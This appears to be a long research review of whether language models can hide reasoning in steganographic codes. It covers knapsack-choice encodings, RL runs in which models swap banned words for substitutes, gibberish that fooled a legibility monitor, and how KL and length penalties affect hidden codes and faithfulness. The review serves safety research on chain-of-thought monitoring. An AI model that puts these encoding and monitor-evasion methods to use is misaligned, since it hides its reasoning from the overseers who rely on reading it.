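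An earlier positive result also looks doubtful. In 2025, Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 did slightly better on a tracking task when asked to hide its steps in a subtle code (75.6% against 72.1%). But Schulz and colleagues noticed that the prompts describing the code also explained the task more fully than the baseline prompt. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they tested seven models of similar ability. Adding the missing explanation to the baseline prompt raised accuracy by 3.6 to 8.3 points in six of them.

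In a larger follow-up, two models still gained 3.7 and 5.3 points with one of the codes. But when the researchers decoded the models' steps, they were no better than chance. The instruction to encode each step may have made the models go through the task one move at a time. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, but a better score isn't enough to establish that a model is reasoning in code.

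### A task full of arbitrary choices

All three methods succeeded with one type of request. In a knapsack problem, the goal is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. The model had to try a number of random packings and report the best. Since it doesn't matter which packings the model tries, its choice of items can carry the hidden values.

With eight worked examples, GPT-5.5 tracked the lamp through 24 instructions and recorded every state correctly. It gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no steps, which is no better than guessing. The accuracy of the other eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, fell to chance, for most of them within the first few steps.

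Qwen3.6-35B had stalled at 69% with a formatting code, but it reached 100% on a nine-step version within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning was also fast, with the larger Qwen3.5-397B learning messaging by step 25 and steganographic reasoning by step 50.

These reinforcement learning runs rewarded each hidden value, which no developer would do by accident. Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer and still reducing the reward for suspicious text. The smaller model stayed near chance for all 40 training steps. The larger one reached 100% accuracy by step 30, after fewer than 2,000 attempts, and its hidden steps became fully accurate even though nothing rewarded them directly.

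Reinforcement learning probably strengthened an ability the larger model already partly had. The prompt still described the code, and the same model had stayed above chance until about the twelfth step when given worked examples without training. Its text was also fairly suspicious, with an average score of 5.2, though the score was still falling when training stopped.

### Do the models use their hidden steps?

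To check whether the hidden steps were load-bearing, the researchers changed one recorded value and let the model continue from there.

Suppose the inputs to the running total are 2, 1, 1 and 3. The total's remainders after division by 3 are 2, 0, 1 and 1. If the researchers change the second remainder from 0 to 1, a model that reads its own text will continue with 2 and 2, while one that recomputes the total from the prompt will write 1 and 1.

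The table shows what happened to the values after the error. The remaining values matched neither pattern.

| Model and task | Followed the error | Returned to the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small, sums | 53% | 24% |
| Inkling-Small, cups | 52% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120B, cups | 39% | 18% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, cups | 32% | 31% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, sums | 28% | 43% |

The two models that learned the knapsack version through reinforcement learning used their hidden steps much more consistently, with 84% and 71% of later values following the error. For Qwen3.6-35B on sums, an error in the first value affected only 2.5% of later values, an error in the fourth affected 45%, and errors after the fourth affected between 80% and 95%.

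These models can apparently compute about three or four steps internally and need their written steps beyond that. The failed runs lost accuracy at about the same point. Schulz and colleagues call this good but not conclusive evidence that the successful models reason through the code. A corrupted text is unlike anything the model would normally write, so the test shows only which one the model follows when its written steps and internal computation disagree.

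### Four jobs in one pass

Models learn to hide values, and they also learn to reason in a strange notation, so the difficulty must come from combining the two. Schulz and colleagues suggest that combining them requires too much to happen in a single forward pass.

| Behavior | Read the last value | Compute the next one | Encode it | Write the cover text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | No, the prompt gives the values | No | Yes | Yes |
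| Encoded reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Steganographic reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, in arbitrary choices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

This would explain why the knapsack problem is so much easier. When any choice of items is acceptable, the pass that makes the choice has nothing else to do, and the task becomes much like encoded reasoning. But the researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and they didn't design their experiments to test it.

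*NEST*, a separate paper that prompted 34 models, also attributes the difficulty to reasoning and encoding at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 could hide a list of eight digits without a mistake, so the models had enough room to hide information. Yet every model did better on the reasoning tasks when it wrote meaningless filler before its answer than when it tried to reason in a hidden code. This supports the claim that the combination is the hard part, but it doesn't show that the limit lies in the single pass.

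*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) provides some indirect evidence by testing how well two models kept a count while carrying a second task. Two control tasks of matched size left the models' counting limit between 90% and 103% of normal, while one other task in each model lowered it further. Interference therefore seems to depend more on the kind of extra work than on the amount of extra text.

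The knapsack problem also differs from the formatting codes in how far apart its hidden values are, which complicates the explanation. The model writes out the arithmetic for each packing, so dozens of tokens separate one hidden value from the next. It could use the forward passes that produce those tokens to prepare the next value. A code that marks every word leaves almost no gap. If the longer gap helps, a model could make hidden reasoning easier by spreading it over a longer text.

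Some formatting codes also leave a gap, because they record only one value per sentence, but prompted models still couldn't reason covertly with them. This suggests that the free choice matters more than the gap. But the published training runs with formatting codes used one value per word or space, so nobody has checked whether a model could be trained to use a sentence-level code. That experiment would help separate the two explanations.

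### Length isn't the obstacle

The code that the models learned fastest used ordinary words. It was also the shortest, because the model wrote only its steps. In the reinforcement learning run, the model wrote five words, with a limit of 20 tokens. So this comparison can't separate the effect of familiar words on learning speed from the effect of short texts.

Messaging and steganographic reasoning make a cleaner comparison, because in the reinforcement learning runs both used the same code, the same type of request and the same limit of 1,024 tokens. Messaging reached near-perfect accuracy, while steganographic reasoning stalled. A penalty per token would affect both about equally, so it can't explain why hidden reasoning is hard. The amount of information wasn't the obstacle either, since messaging encoded just as many values in the text.

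The restraint claim holds up less well in the knapsack problem. The model has to pick some items for every packing, so the code adds no tokens. The hidden steps carry reasoning that the model needs, and one model learned to use them from a reward on the final answer. This is close to the strongest evidence there could be against the claim, although the researchers supplied the code and chose a request with room for it.

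Ordinary work also leaves room for a hidden code. Schulz and colleagues point out that the transcripts of AI agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program, and recommend that monitors examine these especially closely.

### How far the results reach

The study mostly gives an upper limit on how well models can reason in a hidden code, because the researchers explained the codes to the models and rewarded or demonstrated the behavior. The hidden tasks were also far simpler than planning an escape from a developer's control. If models fail even with this much help, they are unlikely to succeed by accident.

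This limit is less certain for the strongest models. Schulz and colleagues trained two open models with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned others of up to 975 billion parameters, but they only prompted the frontier models. In several of their comparisons, only the more capable model succeeded. Larger models don't always succeed, though. Inkling, the largest model they fine-tuned, was still performing at chance when its run ended.

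They also tried only a few kinds of code. Their method required codes that a program could apply to a finished text, which ruled out rewording. They therefore never tested reasoning through synonyms. *StegoBench* fine-tuned models on 18 codes for hiding messages and found that training works when the code consists of local choices of tokens. Two codes that substitute words had error rates of 0.2% to 3.2% per hidden bit, while codes that depend on the structure of the text were much less reliable. Models can therefore learn to send messages through word choice, but it is still unknown whether they can learn to reason that way. Schulz and colleagues concede that some inconspicuous code might work with any text and be as easy to learn as the knapsack one, though they consider it unlikely.

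No outside group appears to have repeated the training experiments. On December 4, 2026, a team that includes Schulz published a follow-up on LessWrong, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*. In it, Shiromani describes a test for whether a model can reason in a hidden code, based on how training on one skill affects another.

Hidden reasoning may also be easier for newer models. Schulz and colleagues ran their prompting experiments in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. They set aside a separate obstacle, models' limited control over their chain of thought, but that control may also be increasing. In March, OpenAI reported that one small model's control fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, but by November it had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control.

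If the limit is how much work fits into one pass, looping through the model's layers could raise it. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the concern over reports that Astra works this way. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even a doubling could matter, because nobody has measured how close current models are to fitting all four jobs into one pass.

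## Which codes reinforcement learning can find

In the knapsack experiments, the prompt described the code, but in ordinary training the model has to come across one by accident. Its chance of finding a code depends on how likely it was to write that code before training, and on whether an incomplete version already earns some reward.

### Waiting for the first success

In reinforcement learning, the model commonly attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. Suppose one of sixteen attempts succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is about 0.06, so training makes the successful attempt more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all sixteen fail, every reward equals the average and training doesn't change the model's behavior.

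In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a maze-like puzzle with ten branches of ten points each. The model found no correct paths before training, and neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor three methods meant for cases where success is rare raised its score above zero. All four methods worked on an easier puzzle with three branches of three points each, where the model started with about 20% success.

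If the model uses a code with probability p in each attempt, the code first appears after 1/p attempts on average. About 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If a code needs ten synonym choices, and the model makes each one independently with probability 0.1, the probability of all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. It's easier to add logarithms than to multiply probabilities. Each choice contributes −ln 0.1 = 2.3 nats, so ten contribute 23. (A nat is the natural-logarithm version of a bit, and equals 1.44 bits.) Thirty cipher tokens with probability 0.0001 each come to 30 × 9.21 = 276 nats, or one chance in 10¹²⁰.

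A training run with four million attempts should produce an output about 15 nats away. That is enough for six of the synonym choices at once but only one of the cipher tokens. Ten times as many attempts would add only 2.3 nats.

Treating the tokens as independent overstates how hard the cipher is to find, because a model that has written a few words of rot13 is much more likely to continue in rot13. If the first five tokens each have probability 0.0001 and the other 25 each have probability 0.5, the total falls to 63 nats, which still means more than 10²⁷ attempts.

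### What partial reward changes

These calculations assume that only the complete code earns a reward. If each choice earns some reward by itself, the model can learn to make one choice reliably before finding the next, so the waiting times add instead of multiplying.

| | Ten synonyms at 0.1 | Thirty cipher tokens at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 23 nats | 276 nats |
| Attempts if only the full code earns a reward | 10¹⁰ | 10¹²⁰ |
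| Attempts if each choice earns its own reward | about 100 | about 300,000 |

A run with four million attempts could find even the cipher if it earned partial reward, but a cipher rarely does. A model that writes half its working in rot13 leaves the other half for the monitor to read, and has probably made its task harder. Anthropic's *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* argues more generally that a model that only partly disguises its reasoning may perform worse while getting caught just as often.

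Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give a theoretical version of the waiting-time argument. They define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between an output's probability under the best policy and its probability under the starting model. For a policy that always makes all ten synonym choices, the ratio is 10¹⁰. Unless the KL penalty is strong, any algorithm in their framework must draw at least roughly that many samples. Under further assumptions, if the algorithm explores step by step, the ratio for single tokens, which here is only 10, replaces the ratio for whole outputs. Their proofs cover a simplified class of models.

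Experiments also show that partial reward can help a great deal. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers trained a model on programming problems that it had never completely solved. They first gave it credit for each test its program passed, then rewarded only programs that passed every test. After the switch, the model suddenly found the key strategy and went from solving almost none of the problems to almost all of them, given several tries at each. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) likewise attributes many failures to all-or-nothing rewards rather than to reinforcement learning itself. But partial reward doesn't guarantee success. In one of that paper's experiments, a model's average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave a fully correct answer.

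The partial reward also has to come from something other than eventual success. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested score each step by how often attempts that continue from it succeed. When none succeed, every step gets the same score and the model learns nothing. Rewarding the right final answer has the same weakness for a hidden code, because a half-formed code gets no reward until it helps the model reach that answer.

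### What the KL penalty charges

With a KL penalty, the model maximizes

average reward − β × D, where D = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the model's current probability of writing the output y, π₀(y) is its probability before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this rule. Setting the derivative to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

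ln π(y) = ln π₀(y) + R(y)/β + constant

where R(y) is the reward for y. The best policy therefore multiplies each starting probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results. An output that was extremely unlikely at the start stays unlikely unless its extra reward is large compared with β.

A model that always makes the ten synonym choices moves 23 nats from the reference model, and one that always writes the thirty cipher tokens moves 276. Prakash and Buvanesh describe a β of 0.001 as the current standard. At that setting, the KL penalty is 0.023 for the synonyms and 0.276 for the cipher, while a right answer typically earns a reward of 1. The cipher's KL penalty is twelve times as large, but a model would still gain reward overall if the cipher helped it avoid a separate penalty of 0.3.

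A β of 0.1 would raise the penalties to 2.3 and 27.6. With rewards between 0 and 1, both penalties would exceed the reward for any right answer. The best policy could make an output at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was before training, so it would use the ten-synonym code fewer than three times per million attempts.

A code that keeps words at their normal frequencies is also penalized, because the penalty compares probabilities given all the preceding text, including the prompt. Suppose a model used to choose between "big" and "large" at random, and now chooses "large" whenever the lamp is on and "big" whenever it is off. Over many texts the two words may be as common as before, but in each text the choice is now certain instead of even. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of divergence per hidden bit. At the standard setting, the penalty for a hundred hidden bits is 0.07.

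At its usual strength, the KL penalty therefore does little to restrain hidden codes. It rises in proportion to the number of nats, whereas the expected number of attempts before a code first appears rises exponentially. A model would never find the thirty-token cipher, even though the penalty for using it would be small.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning seems to keep a model near its starting point even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, rewarding only success and leaving out the penalty. Reinforcement learning reached the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning with a much smaller shift in the model's probabilities.

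Their explanation is that the model learns from its own attempts. Suppose it solves a problem in plain English 20% of the time and in some private code one time in a million. If training keeps the successes and discards the failures, plain English is still 200,000 times as common as the code. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the distribution left after discarding the failures is the closest to the starting model of all distributions that always succeed. They also prove that reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy, assuming a success-or-failure reward and some conditions on which policies the model can represent.

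To check the explanation, they compared four training methods on the science questions. The model stayed close to its starting point under the two methods that used its own attempts, whether or not the training included failed attempts, and moved further under the two that used outside examples. This fits Fang and Marks's rot13 model, which learned the cipher from examples and did not have to discover it on its own.

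The result is good news for readable reasoning as long as plain English earns as much reward as the alternatives. If a developer penalizes plain wording, the successful policy closest to the original model may be one that uses substitutes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested models of moderate size, and they note that the link between how far training shifts a model and what it forgets is unknown for frontier models.

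### Substitutes for forbidden words

*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* shows which substitutes a model finds for penalized strings. Skaf and colleagues rewarded models for right answers and penalized them whenever their reasoning contained a string from a forbidden list. They didn't tell the models to hide anything.

In the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct multiplied two numbers, and the list of banned terms covered ways of writing multiplication. When the list contained only the asterisk, the model switched to "times". When the researchers banned that and several other words, it used the mathematical typesetting code for a centered dot. When they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a Unicode character that looks almost like an asterisk. The three runs took about 60, 80 and 110 minutes on two rented processors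 and cost roughly $8, $11 and $15.

This penalty gave the model partial reward for each forbidden string it replaced. With n forbidden strings of equal weight, the penalty was 1 − e⁻⁰·²ⁿ, so going from ten strings to nine reduced it by 0.03, and going from one to none reduced it by 0.18. The substitutes also worked immediately, because "times" already means multiplication.

The coin task is the lamp problem with a coin in place of the lamp. The list banned "Heads" and "Tails" and later their initials, which removed the most obvious substitutes. In successful runs, the model wrote the two sides as R and L, S and D, or P and D.

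Skaf and colleagues see no connection in meaning between these letters and the words they replaced. But the letters may not be completely arbitrary, since S and D are the initials of "same" and "different", and the puzzle describes each flip by comparing it with the one before.

This code was much harder to find. Only one of three runs with different random seeds succeeded within six hours, and each run cost about $48. To help, the researchers had already kept the model's choices varied, shaped the reward, and let the model learn the task before they introduced any penalty. The model learned faster and more reliably when they suggested a pair of code words in the prompt. It also learned faster when they added ready-made successful answers, up to a tenth of each training batch. They call this weak but promising evidence that exploration is the bottleneck. The code is probably hard to find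 because R means nothing until the model uses it consistently for one side of the coin, so the first few uses don't help.

Once learned, the letters were load-bearing. The researchers started the model's reasoning for it and let it continue:

| What the researchers wrote | Final answers correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% |
| The label for the first flip, without a letter | 98% |
| The label and R | 56% |
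| The label and L | 55% |

A fixed letter is correct for about half the problems. Assuming the model answered all of those correctly, as it nearly did without interference, it recovered from a wrong letter only about one time in eight.

The third task used stories about what different characters know and believe. The researchers penalized a 7-billion-parameter model for writing the characters' names. It began to use nicknames, initials, other names and vague nouns instead, and almost immediately did the same with names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned to disguise names in general. The researchers report the replacement test only for the coin task, and some of the sample reasoning from the story task is confused, so it's less clear how much the model relied on its substitutes in the story task.

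A prompt can influence which code a model learns, as happened by accident in early versions of this task. The prompt asked for answers in lowercase, and the model began to write names in lowercase too, which the penalty didn't catch. The instruction had made lowercase more likely, and training then reinforced it.

All these penalties used a simple word list. A person can easily follow arithmetic written with "times" in place of an asterisk, so the results show how easily a model gets around a list but provide much less evidence about how it would hide its reasoning from a reader.

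Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, measured how much of a text's useful information only the trained model could use. They trained models on the coin task with prescribed code words. With four code words, a model that hadn't learned the code missed 92% of the benefit. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and conveyed the applicant's nationality through a positive or negative tone. Its decisions were about 90% accurate, compared with 70% for the honest rule, but the original, untrained model benefited just as much from the summaries. A code built from ordinary meanings is easy for other models to read. Other models can also decode arbitrary words, since untrained models increasingly worked out the coin code when given more tokens to think.

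### A search that found nothing useful

*Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning* also describes an experiment with a much broader penalty, and *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* reports that experiment in more detail. The base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B earned reward for solving mathematics problems and for reasoning that didn't look like mathematics or English. The prompt told the model its reasoning could be weird.

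Claude 3.5 Haiku rated how unreadable the reasoning was on a smooth scale from 0 to 1, which was meant to provide the partial reward that a search needs. Ordinary algebra scored 0 and random characters scored 1. Reasoning with most of the vowels removed scored 0.41, the same as a plain sentence about the weather.

The model soon fooled the first version of this monitor by writing a long stretch of gibberish before a readable solution. The researcher then had the monitor pick out the lines that looked most like normal mathematics and rate only those. Against this stronger monitor, the model wrote much the same gibberish for every problem. In about 4,000 training steps, or some four million attempts, it never found reasoning that was both unreadable and useful. It had needed only a tenth as many steps to fool the first version. Its accuracy rose slowly, probably because it got better at answering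 without written reasoning.

The reward formulas help explain where the runs got stuck. The next table applies them to four kinds of output. The run with the stronger monitor used the first formula, and a run with the weaker monitor used the second.

| Output | Bonus for unreadable text even if the answer is wrong | Reward only for right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Readable and correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
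| Vowels removed, correct | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| Gibberish, wrong | 1.5 | 0 |
| Fully unreadable, correct | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Under the first formula, gibberish with a wrong answer received a higher reward than partly disguised reasoning with a right one. Once the model wrote only gibberish, it could raise its reward only by finding a complete, usable code by chance. Under the second formula, removing vowels would have raised the reward if the model kept more than about 55% of its accuracy, but the model never did this. It wrote readable solutions and repeated the last line many times, which partly fooled the monitor.

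The rewards may therefore have caused some of this failure. The researcher also points to the weak model and small-scale training, and Anthropic adds that the experiment lacked proper baselines. The contrast with the word lists is still informative, because the model had dozens of familiar alternatives to a banned asterisk but none when everything readable was penalized.

### What larger models change

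A reader of the Qwen experiment guessed that the model was 10 to 1,000 times too small to develop unreadable but useful reasoning. The knapsack results give this guess some support, since only the larger of two models learned from the final-answer reward to use its hidden steps.

Raising a code's starting probability can help reinforcement learning find it far more than a larger training run does. A hundred times as many attempts adds 4.6 nats, enough for two more synonym choices or half of one cipher token. But a larger model might know a cipher so well that, after some cue in the prompt, it writes each of the thirty tokens with probability 0.5. The total would then fall from 276 nats to 21, less than the ten synonyms require. GPT-4's uneven skill with shift ciphers suggests that such familiarity varies greatly from one code to another.

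A model may also learn a code on an easy problem and then use it on a hard one. When Prakash and Buvanesh added puzzles with five branches of five points to the training, the model learned to solve the large puzzle that every other method had failed to solve. Puzzles with only two branches, or with branches of only two points, didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts that fail on larger puzzles. A production run covers many kinds of problem, so a code that never appears on the hardest ones could still arise on others. The unseen names in the story task show that disguises can carry over in this way, at least within one type of problem.

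The negative result with the 1.5-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that a frontier model would fail. The positive results with small models are stronger evidence that larger models would succeed, since a larger model should know at least as many ways to write "times".

### Length, probability or meaning?

Token length explains little about which codes these models found. The codes R and L are as short as a code can be, yet two of three runs did not find them. The lookalike asterisk takes three bytes, so it may need up to three tokens where an ordinary asterisk needs one, but the model found it in under two hours. None of the rewards included a penalty for each extra token.

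Starting probability fits the results better. The lowercase names are the clearest case, because a change in the prompt made one disguise more likely and the model then adopted it. Meaning helps because words with similar meanings are already likely in the same place, and because the model can use them without first learning what they stand for. Length matters mainly because each additional unlikely token multiplies the waiting time, which a long code made of likely tokens avoids.

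The codes that reinforcement learning finds most easily tend to add few tokens, such as a familiar word used in place of another. Letter ciphers are long and hard to find, but a new tokenizer that shortened them would not make them easier to find unless it also made the model more likely to write them. Nobody seems to have directly separated the effect of a code's length from that of its starting probability. An experiment could do so by banning a word and leaving the model two substitutes with the same starting probability, one a single token long and the other five.

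## How length penalties change written reasoning

Length affects what a model learns only if the developer cuts off long attempts or makes length part of the reward. A cipher that takes twice as many tokens costs a customer twice as much, but the customer pays after training, so the cost can't change the model's weights. Developers have a commercial reason to limit length during training, because long reasoning makes answers slow and expensive to produce. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3.2 with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language.

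### From tokens to reward

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − c × n

Here n is the number of tokens and c is the penalty per token. For illustration, suppose c is 0.0003. A 1,000-token trace with a right answer earns a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The toy cipher has an inflation ratio of 2.25, so the same trace written in the cipher takes 2,250 tokens and earns 1 − 0.675 = 0.325, which is 0.375 less. A code based on synonym choice leaves the trace at 1,000 tokens, so the reward stays at 0.7.

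If the plain trace has N tokens, a code with ratio R loses c × N × (R − 1) in reward. On a 1,000-token trace the cipher loses 0.375, so to break even it has to gain that much elsewhere, for example by avoiding a separate penalty for suspicious reasoning. If that separate penalty is only 0.3, the cipher lowers total reward on a 1,000-token trace but raises it on a 500-token trace, where the length penalty takes away only 0.19.

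The per-token penalty, c, has to suit the length of the model's reasoning. QwQ-32B averages about 10,000 tokens, so a c of 0.0003 would give an average penalty of 3, three times the reward for a right answer. A developer would need a much smaller c, perhaps 0.00003, and the cipher would then again reduce the reward by about 0.38 per trace.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three published methods that apply length pressure differently. ThinkPrune stops each attempt after L tokens and scores whatever the model has written:

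reward = 1 if the first L tokens give the right answer, otherwise 0

L1 puts a target length b in the prompt and penalizes any departure from it, in either direction:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) − α × |b − n|

The group length penalty, which the Kimi team in China used for its k1.5 model, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem:

reward = (1 if right, otherwise 0) + β × s, where s = 0.5 − (n − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

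The shortest attempt has s = 0.5 and the longest has s = −0.5. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short but still loses reward for being long.

The next table applies these rules to a right answer, with α = 0.0003 and β = 0.2 as illustrative values.

| Rule | Plain English or synonym code (1,000 tokens) | Cipher (2,250 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 per token | 0.7 | 0.325 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 1 | 1 |
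| Cut-off at 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Target of 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.625 |
| Target of 2,250 tokens | 0.625 | 1 |
| Group penalty, if these are the shortest and longest attempts | 1.1 | 0.9 |

A cut-off doesn't discourage the cipher until the trace reaches the limit. A long target length can even favor the cipher, although padded plain English would get the same reward. Under the group penalty, the penalties for the shortest and longest attempts always differ by β, whether their lengths differ by 1,250 tokens or by ten.

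Under all these rules, training compares a model's attempts at a problem with one another, so it can push the model back toward English only if some attempts are still in English. If every attempt used the same cipher, the length penalty would favor the shorter ones.

### What the same penalty encourages

A penalty per token also rewards anything that makes a trace shorter. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and a penalty of 0.0003 per token, a model that skips 400 tokens of double-checking gains 0.12 if its answer stays right. Double-checking then increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 12 percentage points.

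Private shorthand can also increase a model's reward. Suppose a model replaces a ten-token phrase it often writes with a single token. Over 20 uses, this saves 180 tokens and raises the reward by 0.054. A reader who never saw the full phrase may not know what the token stands for.

Omitting a single awkward sentence gains much less. Leaving out 30 tokens about wanting to please the user adds 0.009 to the reward. But when all of a model's attempts at a problem are right, their rewards differ only because of length, so even this small gain affects which attempts training favors.

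The same penalty therefore discourages letter ciphers, has no effect on synonym codes, and encourages omissions and any shorthand that saves tokens.

### How short reasoning can get

A length penalty can shorten a model's reasoning without harming accuracy until it removes reasoning the model needs. In *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, Lee, Che and Peng (2025) estimated how much reasoning models need by giving five models from 2024 the same mathematics questions with 31 different instructions. Some instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning, some for only the final answer, and others for bullet points, Chinese or a limited number of words.

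The token complexity of a question is the minimum number of tokens a model needs to solve it. In the idealized version, the model answers correctly whenever its response is at least that long and incorrectly whenever it is shorter. On one competition problem, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold was about 53 tokens, and only two of the 31 instructions produced responses that didn't fit this rule. Across all the models and tests, the best threshold for each question correctly classified 90% to 97% of responses as right or wrong. These percentages somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because a question that a model always or never solves fits it automatically.

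The average token complexity was far below the length of ordinary step-by-step responses.

| Model and test | Step by step | Told to be concise | Average token complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, competition problems | 635 | 505 | 172 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, competition problems | 373 | 287 | 143 |
| GPT-4o, school word problems | 266 | 190 | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, school word problems | 200 | 136 | 18 |

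Across 15 combinations of model and test, responses could in theory have been 2.6 to 11 times shorter with no loss of accuracy. No real model would achieve these reductions, because it would have to know each question's threshold in advance. The average also counts questions the model never solves as using zero tokens.

The instructions also show which kinds of shorthand save tokens. These are GPT-4o's results on a set of university-style mathematics questions:

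| Instruction | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 81% | 585 |
| Abbreviate words as much as possible | 74% | 275 |
| Use no spaces | 79% | 248 |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% | 221 |
| Use no proper grammar | 79% | 189 |
| Give only the final answer | 42% | 9 |

Abbreviating words gave a lower score than dropping grammar and took 46% more tokens, probably because the tokenizer splits unfamiliar abbreviations. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used more tokens when they abbreviated. The style that used the fewest tokens was therefore English with whole words but reduced grammar, which a monitor can still read. These models were following an instruction, though, and a model trained under a length penalty could learn a better shorthand than it would invent when asked.

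Because ordinary step-by-step English uses more tokens than necessary, it also leaves room for long codes. GPT-4o's average token complexity on the same questions was 121. If a minimal trace worked equally well in the toy cipher, it would take about 272 tokens, less than half as many as ordinary step-by-step English. A cut-off based on current lengths would allow the encoded trace, but a penalty per token would still favor the 121-token English version.

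Newer reasoning models also write much more reasoning than they need. The next table shows how Lewis-Lim and colleagues' training changed the average chain-of-thought length on competition problems, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Before training | ThinkPrune | Group length penalty | L1, target of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,406 (92%) | 1,781 (91%) | 855 (91%) | 347 (68%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,497 (89%) | 1,061 (93%) | 893 (90%) | 436 (69%) |
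| Olmo3-7B | 5,050 (92%) | 3,410 (93%) | 1,467 (90%) | 1,231 (68%) |

The group penalty made the reasoning 3.4 to 6.2 times shorter, and no model lost more than two percentage points of accuracy. The L1 models lost 20 to 24 points at the lowest length target. Shorter reasoning only partly explains this loss, since Olmo3-7B scored 67% with 1,422 tokens under L1 but 90% with 1,467 tokens under the group penalty. Lee and colleagues had found that the results for nearly all their instructions fell on one curve relating length to accuracy, but models trained in different ways don't share a single curve.

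### Does shorter reasoning still explain the answer?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained these three models on 2,223 problems from American mathematics competitions, with 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. They tested the L1 models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. Together with the other two methods, this made 15 settings.

They first measured faithfulness, meaning how accurately the written reasoning reflects the way a model makes its decisions. In most of the tests, the trained model read a description of a person, such as a patient's medical details, and predicted an outcome. Three other models then tried to guess its answer for a similar person, with and without reading its chain of thought. The faithfulness score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasoning provided:

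score = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Before training, Olmo3-7B's reasoning raised the guessers' accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which gives a score of 38%. Under L1 with a target of 512, the score was 22%.

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The four exceptions were Olmo3-7B under ThinkPrune, and Qwen3-8B under ThinkPrune, the group penalty and the 512-token target. The group penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score from 30% to 33%.

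Most of the loss came from models answering less consistently, which makes them harder to predict however good their explanations are. The change in faithfulness correlated strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) and less strongly with the change in length (0.46). In a diabetes test, for instance, the original Olmo3-7B based nearly all its answers on the patient's glucose level. Under L1 with a target of 1,000, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its score fell from 77% to 12%.

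Some of this damage may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics rather than from length pressure. The study can't fully separate the two because it compares each trained model with the original. ThinkPrune is the closest thing to a control because it puts no pressure on attempts that are already short, and it lowered faithfulness in only one of the three models.

The second measure was monitorability, meaning whether a monitor that reads only the chain of thought can detect that something in the prompt changed the answer. One test gave the model information about a user's preferences and checked whether it adjusted its advice to match. On a scale from 0 to 1, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original, although reasoning was up to 70% shorter. The shortest traces still opened with a summary of the user's views and related the answer to them.

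The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a particular wrong option. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less. But at the 512-token target, all three lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

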